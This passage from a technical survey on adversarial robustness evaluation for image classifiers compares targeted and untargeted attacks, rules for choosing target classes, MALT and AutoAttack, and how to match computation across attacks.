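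The argument works for every norm and every classifier. It also covers images that the model already gets wrong, for which both sides are zero. (Strictly, a smallest perturbation may not exist, because the label may change only just beyond a boundary. D and D_t are then the sizes that successful perturbations can approach but not reach, and the equation still holds.)

Suppose that a CIFAR-10 model classifies a picture of a cat correctly, and that the smallest ℓ2 perturbations for the nine wrong classes are:

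| Target | dog | frog | deer | bird | horse | truck | airplane | ship | automobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The smallest untargeted perturbation has size 0.21. At the usual budget of 0.5, a perfect untargeted attack succeeds on this image, and a perfect targeted attack succeeds for five of the nine targets. Across a whole test set, a perfect untargeted attack therefore succeeds at least as often as a perfect targeted attack at the same budget, however the targets are chosen.

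Real attacks have limited computation and return only upper bounds on these distances, so their results may not satisfy the equation. For example, an untargeted run on the cat might stop at 0.26, while a run aimed at "dog" finds a perturbation of size 0.21. Because every targeted success is also an untargeted success, the tester should record 0.21 as the untargeted distance.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack's untargeted and targeted attacks all failed. The targeted attacks try only nine classes. APGD succeeded when aimed at the class with the 18th highest logit on one image and the 52nd highest on the other.

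### Which kind is "stronger"

Papers disagree about which kind of attack is stronger. Carlini and Wagner left untargeted attacks out of their study, calling them "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, wrote that targeted attacks are "much weaker". Both statements are right because they use different meanings of strength.

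Carlini and Wagner compared what attackers can do. An attacker who can make a classifier label a cat as any chosen class can also cause an arbitrary error, but the reverse may not be true. Kurakin and colleagues instead compared how often attacks succeeded in a 2017 contest organised by Google Brain. Teams submitted 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defended classifiers. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 new ImageNet-style images, with ℓ∞ budgets between 4/255 and 16/255. An attack scored a point each time it fooled a defence on an image, and the organisers rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. The best untargeted attack scored 0.78 and the best targeted attack 0.40.

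The contest probably exaggerated the gap because the attackers did not know the defences and could not query them. Their images had to transfer from other models, which a white-box attack does not require. The team that won both attack tracks observed no transfer with its targeted attack, and simply aimed it at several widely used models.

Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, tried to settle the dispute by experiment. Seven steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 84.3% to 44.9% with random targets and to 10.9% without targets. Lindqvist concluded that targeted attacks are much weaker. But accuracy falls by the same amount whichever wrong class the classifier predicts, so the comparison was bound to favour untargeted attacks as long as they worked properly.

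Another of Lindqvist's results seems to come from a fault in the attack or its scoring. The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack with random targets left accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.0%. Carlini and Wagner reported 100% success for the same kind of test on their own CIFAR-10 model. An attack that always reaches a wrong target class reduces accuracy to zero.

In the contest, an attack's worst score was its result against the defence that resisted it best. Every targeted attack had a worst score of 0, meaning that at least one defence stopped it on every image. Lindqvist also says that Kurakin and colleagues found even "worst-case" targeted attacks to be weak, which wrongly suggests that they tested the hardest target classes.

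Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, resolve the dispute by considering attacks and defences separately. An attack that can produce targeted errors is stronger than one that can produce only untargeted errors, but a defence that resists only targeted attacks is weaker than one that resists untargeted attacks.

### Best-case, average-case and worst-case targets

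A targeted result means little without the rule for choosing the target. Carlini and Wagner used three rules:

- Best case: attack every wrong class and keep the easiest. For a perfect attack, this gives the untargeted distance.
- Average case: pick one wrong class at random, with equal chances.
- Worst case: attack every wrong class and keep the hardest.

For the cat above, the best case is 0.21 and the worst case is 0.70. A random target needs 0.48 on average.

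Their 2016 results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were undefended and attacks have since improved. The results still show how much the rule can matter. The table gives mean perturbation sizes for their own attacks, which succeeded on every image. ℓ0 is the number of changed pixels.

| Dataset and norm | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ0 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
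| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, ℓ0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

The mean ℓ2 perturbation in the worst case is 3 times that in the best case on CIFAR-10 and 7 times on ImageNet. For ℓ0, the ratios are 4 and 108. The CIFAR-10 ratios are somewhat too high because the model misclassified about 20% of the images before any attack, and these count as zero in the best case. Without them, the best-case ℓ2 mean would be about 0.17/0.8 = 0.21. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner used only images that the model classified correctly, so the true difference between the datasets is larger than in the table.

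The ImageNet extremes are approximate too. Carlini and Wagner describe sampling 100 target classes per image to save time, although their table labels the columns "untargeted" and "least likely". The easiest or hardest of 100 random classes is usually not the easiest or hardest of all 999.

The rule can also change which attack wins. Carlini and Wagner compared their ℓ∞ attack with iterative gradient sign, an early form of PGD without the random start. On CIFAR-10, both succeeded on every image:

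| Target on CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, mean ℓ∞ | Iterative gradient sign, mean ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |
| Average case | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| Worst case | 0.019 | 0.023 |

Iterative gradient sign found smaller perturbations for the easiest targets, while the Carlini–Wagner attack found smaller ones for random and hard targets. Either attack could appear better if a paper reported results for only one type of target.

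On ImageNet, the untargeted test did not separate the attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack, iterative gradient sign and fast gradient sign, which takes a single step, all had 100% success and a mean ℓ∞ change of 0.004. That is about 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can hold, so no attack could do much better. With random targets, fast gradient sign's success rate fell to 2%, while the other two stayed at 99% or more.

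### Later conventions

Running an attack against every class is expensive, so most later papers choose one target or a few for each image.

Random targets are the most neutral choice. *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks* (2020) used one fixed list of random labels for each dataset. Every attack should get the same list, because separate random draws could give one attack easier targets than another.

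The least likely class is the one the model gives the lowest probability on the original image. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced it as a target to get more interesting mistakes, such as a dog labelled as an airplane. Targeting it approximates the worst case with less computation than trying every class, although the class with the lowest probability is not always the hardest to reach. *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks* (2024) first targeted three random ImageNet classes per image, then repeated the test with the three least likely classes to make it harder.

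The opposite extreme is to target the second most likely class, or more exactly the wrong class with the highest logit. This approximates the best case, because untargeted attacks often end in that class. *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (2022) measured how often this happens on Places-365, a set of scene photographs in 365 classes. When untargeted attacks caused a ResNet-50 to make an error, the error fell in the originally second most likely class 41% of the time with fast gradient sign and 66% with DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest estimated class boundary.

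Some papers instead aim all images at the same class, so the result depends heavily on which class they choose. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) did this with transfer attacks on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. Against one ResNet, the success rate was 95.3% when the target was "bicycle" and 14.6% when it was "road". The paper's explanation is that models recognise some classes by features such as colour, which a small perturbation cannot easily imitate.

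A few papers still report results for the hardest target, or worst case. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) lists these beside its untargeted results. One of its attacks on CIFAR-10 has a 100% success rate in both, so readers have to compare the other measures to see how much harder the worst case was.

Rules that choose the target from a model's own predictions can give different models different targets on the same image, because the least likely class for a ResNet may not be the least likely class for a vision transformer. A fixed random list of targets avoids this problem. Images that the model already misclassifies cause another problem, because the target may happen to be the class it predicts, and the attack then succeeds with no perturbation. The simplest solution is to leave these images out of targeted tests.

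The choice of test can also limit which attacks are compared. DeepFool has no targeted version. In its targeted experiments, *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks* compared its own attack, VFGA, only with Sparse-RS. It excluded SparseFool as inefficient with targets, and B&B because the researchers could not reproduce its targeted version. A targeted ranking may therefore omit the strongest untargeted attack.

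### Nine wrong classes or 999

The choice of target matters more on ImageNet partly because a random target is much less likely to be an easy one:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classes | 9 | 999 |
| Chance that a random target is the easiest | 11% | 0.1% |
| Chance that it is among the five easiest | 56% | 0.5% |
| Runs needed to try every target on 1,000 images | 9,000 | 999,000 |

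On CIFAR-10, more than half of random targets are among the five easiest, so an average-case test is never very far from an untargeted one. On ImageNet, the typical random target ranks about 500th from the easiest. Even the easiest of 100 random targets, as in Carlini and Wagner's tests, ranks about tenth on average.

The number of classes matters because some classes are harder to reach than others. ImageNet contains groups of very similar classes, including 130 kinds of dog and related animals. A picture of one dog breed is therefore similar to many other classes, but much further from hundreds of others, such as vehicles and kitchen tools. CIFAR-10 has a few related pairs, such as cat and dog or automobile and truck, but none nearly as similar as two breeds of sled dog.

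### The price of targeting in recent attacks

*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) reports recent figures for attacks that try to change as few values as possible. It is about a decision-based attack, but it includes two white-box attacks for reference. σ-zero uses gradients to minimise the number of changed values, and PGD-ℓ0 is a version of PGD with an ℓ0 budget. The table gives the median sparsity, the share of an image's values that the attack changed.

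| Attack | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 0.0013 | 0.0036 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| PGD-ℓ0 | 0.0068 | 0.0156 | 0.0005 | 0.0037 |

The CIFAR-10 model is a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet model a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, targeting raises the median number of changed values for σ-zero from about 4 to 11, a factor of 2.8. For PGD-ℓ0, the factor is 2.3.

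On ImageNet, the printed medians for σ-zero differ by a factor of 9, but rounding makes this figure imprecise. A value printed as 0.0001 could be anywhere from 0.00005 to 0.00015, so the true factor could be between about 6 and 19. The PGD-ℓ0 medians differ by a factor of 7.4. They are larger, so rounding affects them less, and the true factor is between about 6.6 and 8.3.

These factors are close to those Carlini and Wagner found ten years earlier, when average-case ℓ0 distances were 2.2 times the best case on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 times on ImageNet. The match may be partly a coincidence, since Carlini and Wagner averaged pixel counts while Zhou and colleagues took medians over individual colour values. Zhou and colleagues also do not say how they chose their targets.

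They also report success rates on ImageNet for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). In per cent, with at most 0.001 of the values changed, or about 150 values in a 224×224 image, these are:

| Attack | ResNet-50, untargeted | ResNet-50, targeted | ViT, untargeted | ViT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 100 | 60.5 | 100 | 57.5 |
| PGD-ℓ0 | 74.0 | 1.0 | 46.5 | 1.5 |

At this limit, targeting lowers σ-zero's success rate by about 40 points on both models, and PGD-ℓ0 almost never succeeds. At a limit of 0.005, both attacks reach 100% on the ResNet-50 in the untargeted test, but in the targeted test σ-zero still reaches 100% and PGD-ℓ0 only 73.5%. As in the older ImageNet results, a targeted test can reveal differences between attacks that an untargeted test does not.

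The targeted σ-zero results need some caution because the published attack is untargeted. Zhou and colleagues made it targeted by changing its loss to use the target class's margin, and a better extension might narrow the gap between targeted and untargeted results. The samples are also small, with 100 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images for each kind of test. The difference between 60.5% and 57.5% is six images, too few to show that the vision transformer is harder to attack.

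### The case for targeted tests on ImageNet

The main argument for targeted tests on ImageNet, made by Kurakin and colleagues in 2016, is that many untargeted errors are trivial, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. They considered untargeted attacks sufficient for CIFAR-10 because it has few classes and all are quite distinct.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) measured how common these errors are. They started with 19,025 validation images that seven models, including two vision transformers, all classified correctly. They built adversarial examples on one model with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and collected 289,244 that also fooled another model. For each example, they compared the second model's wrong class with its predictions for the original image.

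In 71.1% of cases, the wrong class was already among the model's top five predictions for the original image. Since the correct class was first, only four wrong classes could count, and an error spread evenly over all 999 would land in one of them 0.4% of the time. Errors also tended to stay within the same group of animals:

| Group | Classes in group | Errors that stayed in the group | Expected if errors were spread evenly |
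|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and related animals | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Cats and related animals | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether such errors should count as successful attacks. Mistaking one brown dog breed for another is much less serious than a self-driving car misreading a road sign.

These percentages apply only to examples that transferred between models, and the PGD budget was 38/255, more than nine times the customary ImageNet budget. Direct white-box attacks with small budgets might produce a different mix of errors. However, untargeted attacks on a Places-365 ResNet-50 also favoured the most likely wrong classes, which suggests that the pattern is not limited to transfer.

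A targeted test with random classes mostly avoids the problem, because a random ImageNet class is rarely similar to the correct one. Researchers can also keep the attack untargeted and report separately how many errors fall outside the correct class's group. Ozbulak and colleagues published a class hierarchy for this purpose.

The choice is easier when the attacker benefits from only one kind of error. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a malware detector, where the attacker wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and gains nothing if the detector flags a harmless program as malicious. A test of such a system should target the error the attacker wants.

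### Adversarial logit pairing

Targeted tests alone can make a defence look better than it is. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed a defence that they tested on ImageNet only with targeted attacks. They trained a model on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and penalised it when the logits for a clean image differed from those for its attacked version. They reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack with ℓ∞ budgets of up to 16/255, compared with 3.9% for the same training without the penalty and 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

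Kannan and colleagues used random and least likely targets in both training and testing. They cited advice from other researchers that accuracy under targeted attack is more meaningful on ImageNet, because untargeted attacks may only make a classifier mistake one dog breed for a similar one. None of their attacks ran for more than 10 steps.

Engstrom and colleagues tested the models that Kannan and colleagues had released, using PGD with up to 1,000 steps. The results at 16/255 were:

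| Test | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues, targeted | 27.9% | not reported |
| Engstrom and colleagues, random targets | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, untargeted | 0.1% | 99.9% |

With random targets, the model assigned 98.6% of the images to the target class, 0.6% to the correct class, and the remaining 0.8% to another wrong class.

The first row may not describe the same model as the other two. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the new result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from different, unreleased models.

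Even so, the lack of untargeted tests probably explains little of the difference. The main fault was that the search stopped too early. A longer targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6%, and removing the target lowered it by only another half a percentage point. Engstrom and colleagues found that raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the original evaluation code already reduced accuracy significantly.

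The targeted tests were a separate weakness that a longer search would not have fixed. Suppose that the nearest wrong class for an image is 1/255 away, a random target is 6/255 away, and the budget is 4/255. Even a perfect targeted attack fails on this image, although a perturbation of 1/255 would make the model misclassify it. Engstrom and colleagues therefore argue that the advice to use targeted attacks on ImageNet applies to evaluating attacks, not to showing that a defence is secure. Anyone who reports robust accuracy on ImageNet needs an untargeted test, even if many of the errors it finds confuse similar classes, such as two breeds of dog.

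## Using target classes to search for untargeted errors

Some attacks aim at particular classes, but any misclassification counts as a success. One example is "APGD, targeted", which an earlier table listed with a robust accuracy of 44.28% on a CIFAR-10 model. Each of its nine runs aimed at a different wrong class, but a run aimed at "dog" also succeeded if the model predicted "frog", so the result belongs in a table of untargeted attacks.

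The word "targeted" in such a name describes how the attack searches, not its goal. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) introduced MultiTargeted in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* and described it as a "PGD-based untargeted attack with an alternative surrogate loss". Scionis and colleagues treat targets in minimum-norm attacks the same way.

Confusing the two can badly distort a comparison. On the cat image from the previous section, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, a perfect attack with one random target succeeds one time in nine, while a perfect search over all nine targets (Carlini and Wagner's "best case") always succeeds.

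### Why aiming at a class helps

An untargeted attack that uses the logit difference pushes the input towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. That class's logit may never exceed the correct class's logit within the budget.

Suppose the input is a single number and the budget allows a change δ between −0.1 and 0.1. One wrong class scores 1 − 5δ below the correct class, so the gap is always at least 0.5. Another scores 1 + 15δ below it and becomes the top class once δ is below −0.067. If an untargeted attack starts at a positive δ, the first wrong class is closer, and the gradient leads to δ = 0.1, where the attack fails. From a negative δ, the gradient leads to −0.1, where it succeeds. Two random starts therefore find the error 75% of the time, while one targeted run for each wrong class always finds it. Gowal and colleagues use an example with the same odds.

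They also proved that, for a linear classifier and a convex set of permitted images, one run per wrong class always finds the best perturbation. Budgets in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ all give convex sets. The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, but adversarially trained models tend to behave almost linearly near an image.

Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with tuned PGD at equal computation. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, MultiTargeted reduced robust accuracy to 44.05% and 53.07%, compared with 44.51% and 53.70% for PGD. PGD did better on an MNIST model that was far from linear, reducing robust accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. On three ImageNet models, MultiTargeted beat PGD even when it targeted only the two highest-scoring wrong classes. One of these ImageNet models looked more robust than another under PGD, but the two were about equal under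 MultiTargeted.

### AutoAttack's four parts

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks target specific classes. The settings below come from Croce and Hein, and the pass counts per image come from *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*.

| Part | Targets | Length | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | none | 100 iterations | 100 | 100 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 | 100 iterations each | 900 | 900 |
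| FAB, targeted | 9 | 100 iterations each | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | none | 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | | | 7,827 | 1,900 |

The total of 9,727 passes is a maximum, because images that an early attack breaks don't go through the later ones. The name "AutoAttack" can also refer to different versions. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a version in which APGD-DLR and FAB are untargeted, and calls the version in the table "Targeted AutoAttack".

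Croce and Hein's nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. Fixing the number at nine keeps computation and memory use from growing with the number of classes, which matters most for FAB. At every iteration, untargeted FAB estimates the boundary between the correct class and every other class, so it computes the gradient of every logit. For one CIFAR-10 image, that is 10 × 3,072 = 30,720 numbers. For a 224×224 ImageNet image, it is 1,000 × 150,528, or about 150 million numbers, which take up 600 megabytes at four bytes each. Targeted FAB estimates only the boundary between the correct class and the target.

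Croce and Hein also compared the untargeted attacks, with five random restarts, against the targeted ones with nine classes. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD-DLR left lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. Targeted FAB did so in 29 of 32, with two ties. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

| Model and ℓ∞ budget | APGD-DLR, untargeted | APGD-DLR, targeted | FAB, untargeted | FAB, targeted |
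|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues, 8/255 | 46.03 | 44.28 | 45.41 | 44.75 |
| CIFAR-10, Kim and Wang, 8/255 | 48.41 | 35.93 | 38.88 | 35.41 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 4/255 | 32.0 | 27.7 | not run | 28.4 |

On the 24 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the median improvement was about 2.8 points for APGD and 0.4 for FAB. On MNIST, the untargeted versions usually did better.

This comparison favoured the targeted attacks because they used nine runs of 100 iterations instead of five, or 1.8 times as many iterations. The extra computation probably doesn't explain most of the gain for APGD, since Gowal and colleagues also found an advantage for targeted attacks at equal computation. It could explain some of the small differences for FAB.

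### Nine classes out of 999

Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, 9% of them on CIFAR-100 and 0.9% on ImageNet. The order of the targets affects only how soon an attack succeeds on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the rule for choosing them also determines which wrong classes the attack tries. Running 100 iterations of APGD on each of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes would take about 200,000 passes per image, compared with 1,800 for nine targets.

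A few high-scoring classes are often enough. Gao and colleagues ranked the wrong classes by their probability on the original image, which gives the same order as the logits. On adversarially trained ResNet-18 models, they compared attacks on the top few classes with attacks on all of them:

| Dataset | Successes kept, top 3 | Time, top 3 | Successes kept, top 5 | Time, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
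| CIFAR-10 | 99.13% | 33.6% | 99.78% | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.49% | 3.1% | 99.82% | 5.1% |

They also tried the classes in order and stopped at the first success. With three targets, this brought the total time saved to 76% on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% on CIFAR-100. Stopping early is safe when the test measures only whether an attack succeeds within a fixed budget. A minimum-norm attack has to continue, because a later target may need a smaller perturbation.

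### MALT: ranking classes by estimated distance

A high logit does not always mean that a class is close. MALT, short for Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting, also considers how quickly each class can catch up with the correct one. Its score comes from the case of a linear classifier, where

z_i(x) = w_i · x + b_i,

and w_i is the gradient of logit i. Let g_i = z_y − z_i be the gap between the correct class and class i. A perturbation δ closes the gap when

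(w_i − w_y) · δ = g_i.

The left side can't exceed ‖w_i − w_y‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that value only when δ points in the direction of w_i − w_y. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that brings class i level is therefore

D_i = g_i / ‖w_i − w_y‖₂.

Suppose an image has just two pixel values and the model correctly classifies it as a cat:

| Class | Logit | Gap | Gradient minus cat's gradient | Length | Distance |
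|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4.0 | – | – | – | – |
| dog | 3.5 | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.50 |
| frog | 3.0 | 1.0 | (−3, 4) | 5 | 0.20 |

"Dog" has the second-highest score, but a smaller perturbation is enough to reach "frog". The perturbation (−0.12, 0.16) has length 0.20 and exactly closes the score gap to "frog", since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.0. At a budget of 0.3, an attack would succeed if it targeted "frog" but fail if it targeted only "dog".

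For a neural network, MALT replaces the fixed weights with the gradients at the original image. It computes the score for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then runs targeted APGD on the nine with the smallest estimated distances, stopping at the first success. The ranking is reliable only if the gradients change little between the image and the boundary. The researchers proved a version of this condition for two-layer networks under strong assumptions, and their measurements suggest it holds approximately for larger networks.

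The formula is for ℓ2, but the researchers tested MALT with ℓ∞ budgets. For ℓ∞, the linear distance divides the gap by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient difference, which can change the order of the classes. For example, two classes might both have gaps of 1, with a gradient difference of 5 on a single pixel value for the first class and 2 on each of four pixel values for the second. The first class is nearer in ℓ2, where the distances are 0.20 and 0.25, but the second is nearer in ℓ∞, where they are 0.20 and 0.125.

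### MALT against AutoAttack

The results on three ImageNet models at 4/255 were as follows. Swin is a kind of vision transformer and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network.

| Model | Robust accuracy, MALT | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | MALT's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 59.84% | 59.90% | 5.2 times |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.82% | 58.88% | 5.2 times |
| Swin-B | 56.54% | 56.56% | 5.0 times |

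With 5,000 test images, these differences are three, three and one additional successes. MALT also succeeded on one or two more images for each of two other ConvNeXt models. The additional successes include the two images mentioned earlier, where the target classes that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, outside AutoAttack's nine targets. Scoring all the classes instead of the top 100 didn't change the result on Swin-L.

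On four CIFAR-100 models, robust accuracy was 0 to 0.07 points lower under MALT than under AutoAttack, and MALT ran 3.4 to 3.9 times as fast. These accuracies are less comparable because the researchers kept the best of five MALT runs and took AutoAttack's figures from the RobustBench website.

MALT is faster than AutoAttack mostly because it leaves out the three parts other than targeted APGD. MALT needs at most 1,900 passes per image, while targeted APGD with the usual nine classes needs 1,800. On Croce and Hein's ImageNet ResNet-50, targeted APGD alone left 27.7% robust accuracy and all four parts together left 27.6%, a difference of one image in 1,000. MALT's ranking should therefore be compared with targeted APGD on the nine highest logits. In that comparison on Swin-L, MALT's targets produced more successes in total and more on the first target.

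Leaving out the other parts is riskier on unusual defences. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model whose output changes in jumps, so its gradients are a poor guide for attacks. Targeted APGD left robust accuracy at 32.34% and targeted FAB found no errors, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left it at 20.44%. MALT uses gradients both to rank the classes and to attack them, so it would probably overestimate the robustness of such a model.

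### Later work on target selection

In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) search for untargeted errors without a list of target classes. Their Probability Margin Attack increases a margin, defined as the highest wrong-class probability minus the correct class's probability. The most probable wrong class can change during the run, and the other classes also affect the gradient through the softmax. On 11 ImageNet models, 100 steps of the attack left robust accuracy 0.08 to 0.34 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did. Xie and colleagues put its running time at 3% of AutoAttack's.

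Attacking a list of target classes still helped. Of 16 attacks paired with the paper's own attack on CIFAR-10, APGD with nine target classes improved it most. Across 29 models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this pair always left lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by 0.02 to 0.15 percentage points, and took about a quarter as long.

The pool of minimum-norm attacks that Scionis and colleagues assembled also included targeted runs and random restarts. Their automatic allocation divided 12,000 queries, counting forward and backward passes, like this:

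| Norm | First untargeted runs | Random restarts | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| ℓ1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| ℓ∞ | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |

When only 4,000 queries were available, none went to targeted runs in any norm. The ℓ∞ result may differ from that of Gowal and colleagues because they compared variants of one attack at a fixed budget. Scionis and colleagues measured what targets add to a pool that already contains several different attacks, and they scored the whole curve.

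### What a table should disclose

A table that includes these attacks should give the number of targets, the rule for choosing them and the total computation per image. It should also indicate whether reaching a wrong class other than the target counts as a success. It does for the four attacks below, so all of them are untargeted tests. The pass counts are upper limits, calculated with one forward and one backward pass per iteration.

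| Attack | Targets tried | How chosen | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiTargeted, longest CIFAR-10 test | 9 | every wrong class | 360,000 |
| Targeted APGD in AutoAttack | 9 | highest logits | 1,800 |
| Gao and colleagues, three targets | 3 | highest probabilities | 120 |
| MALT | 9 | smallest estimated distance among 100 candidates | 1,900 |

A tester comparing rules for choosing targets should also keep the loss the same. Gao and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD per target on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and changed only the loss. The attack succeeded on 5,219 images with the plain logit difference and on 5,078 with targeted DLR. That gap of 1.4 percentage points is more than 20 times MALT's largest gain over AutoAttack on ImageNet.

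## Giving attacks equal access and equal computation

The attacks in the last table use between 120 and 360,000 passes per image, so ranking them by their results would partly rank them by how much computation they used. Access to the model also matters, because one backward pass gives an attack thousands of useful numbers, while a label query may give it only a yes or no. To compare attacks fairly, researchers have to match both computation and access, or state where they differ.

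### Why equal iterations are not equal computation

Many papers give every attack the same number of iterations. On one image, 100 iterations can require very different amounts of computation:

| Attack, 100 iterations | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| An attack that computes the gradients of two logits separately | 100 | 200 | 300 |
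| PGD from five starting points | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Carlini–Wagner with nine values of c | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |

The second row describes some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Both attacks need the gradient of the difference between two logits, which takes one backward pass, but Cinà and colleagues found that the code for these versions runs two.

Attacks also differ in their balance of forward and backward passes. In AttackBench's CIFAR-10 tests, the sparse attack VFGA used an average of 388 forward passes and 18 backward passes per image, while one library's version of EAD, an ℓ1 attack, used 334 forward and 1,665 backward. A limit on only one kind of pass would barely restrict an attack that mostly uses the other. AttackBench therefore limits the sum, as do Scionis and colleagues. This treats a forward pass and a backward pass as equal computation, which is only roughly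 true.

### AttackBench's counter

Rewriting every attack to respect a common limit would risk introducing new errors. Cinà and colleagues instead put the model inside a wrapper that looks like an ordinary model to the attack:

1. The wrapper counts each forward and backward pass separately for every image, because images in the same batch may reach the limit at different times.
2. It stores the smallest perturbation so far that fooled the model.
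3. After 2,000 passes on an image, it returns the correct class for every forward pass and a gradient of zero for every backward pass.

The attack can then finish without crashing, but it gets no more useful information. If it found perturbations of size 0.30 after 1,200 passes, 0.25 after 1,900 and 0.22 after 2,400, AttackBench would record 0.25. Storing the best perturbation also helps attacks whose code returns the last image tried, which may not be the best one.

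The limit of 2,000 passes allows 1,000 iterations, a common choice in earlier papers, for an attack that uses one forward and one backward pass per iteration. The Carlini–Wagner attack usually runs for far longer, so Cinà and colleagues shortened its whole search to fit the limit. Other attacks with long schedules need similar care. If an attack is set to reduce its step size over 5,000 iterations, stopping it after 1,000 tests only its coarse early search.

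Some attacks stop well before the limit. On ImageNet, one version of EAD used 609 passes per image, while PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack, used 1,998. PDPGD had the higher optimality score, 0.973 against 0.907. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close an attack's robustness curve comes to the empirical frontier. The result does not show which attack would score higher with 600 passes each.

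Testing attacks at several computation limits would show whether the comparison depends on the limit. Scionis and colleagues compared their combined attacks with AutoAttack on 13 models that they had not used to choose the combination. For ℓ1, their attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 models with 4,000 passes per image and on all 13 with 12,000. They also found that some attacks in the pool needed only 100 or 200 passes, because longer runs rarely improved the result.

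### What pass counts miss

Two attacks can use the same number of passes and take very different amounts of time. These are AttackBench results on ImageNet, where BIM is the iterative gradient sign attack, and AdvLib and Foolbox are attack libraries:

| Attack and code | Norm | Optimality score | Forward passes | Backward passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, original code | ℓ1 | 0.980 | 693 | 673 | 1,086 |
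| PDPGD, AdvLib | ℓ1 | 0.973 | 999 | 999 | 339 |
| BIM, Foolbox | ℓ∞ | 0.980 | 1,000 | 990 | 1,294 |
| APGD, AdvLib | ℓ∞ | 0.970 | 1,000 | 990 | 334 |

The two ℓ1 attacks have similar scores, but APGD took 3.2 times as long as PDPGD despite using about a third fewer passes. Cinà and colleagues attribute this to APGD's original code and to the search over budgets that turns it into a minimum-norm attack. One of the two ℓ∞ attacks took 3.9 times as long as the other, although both used the same number of passes.

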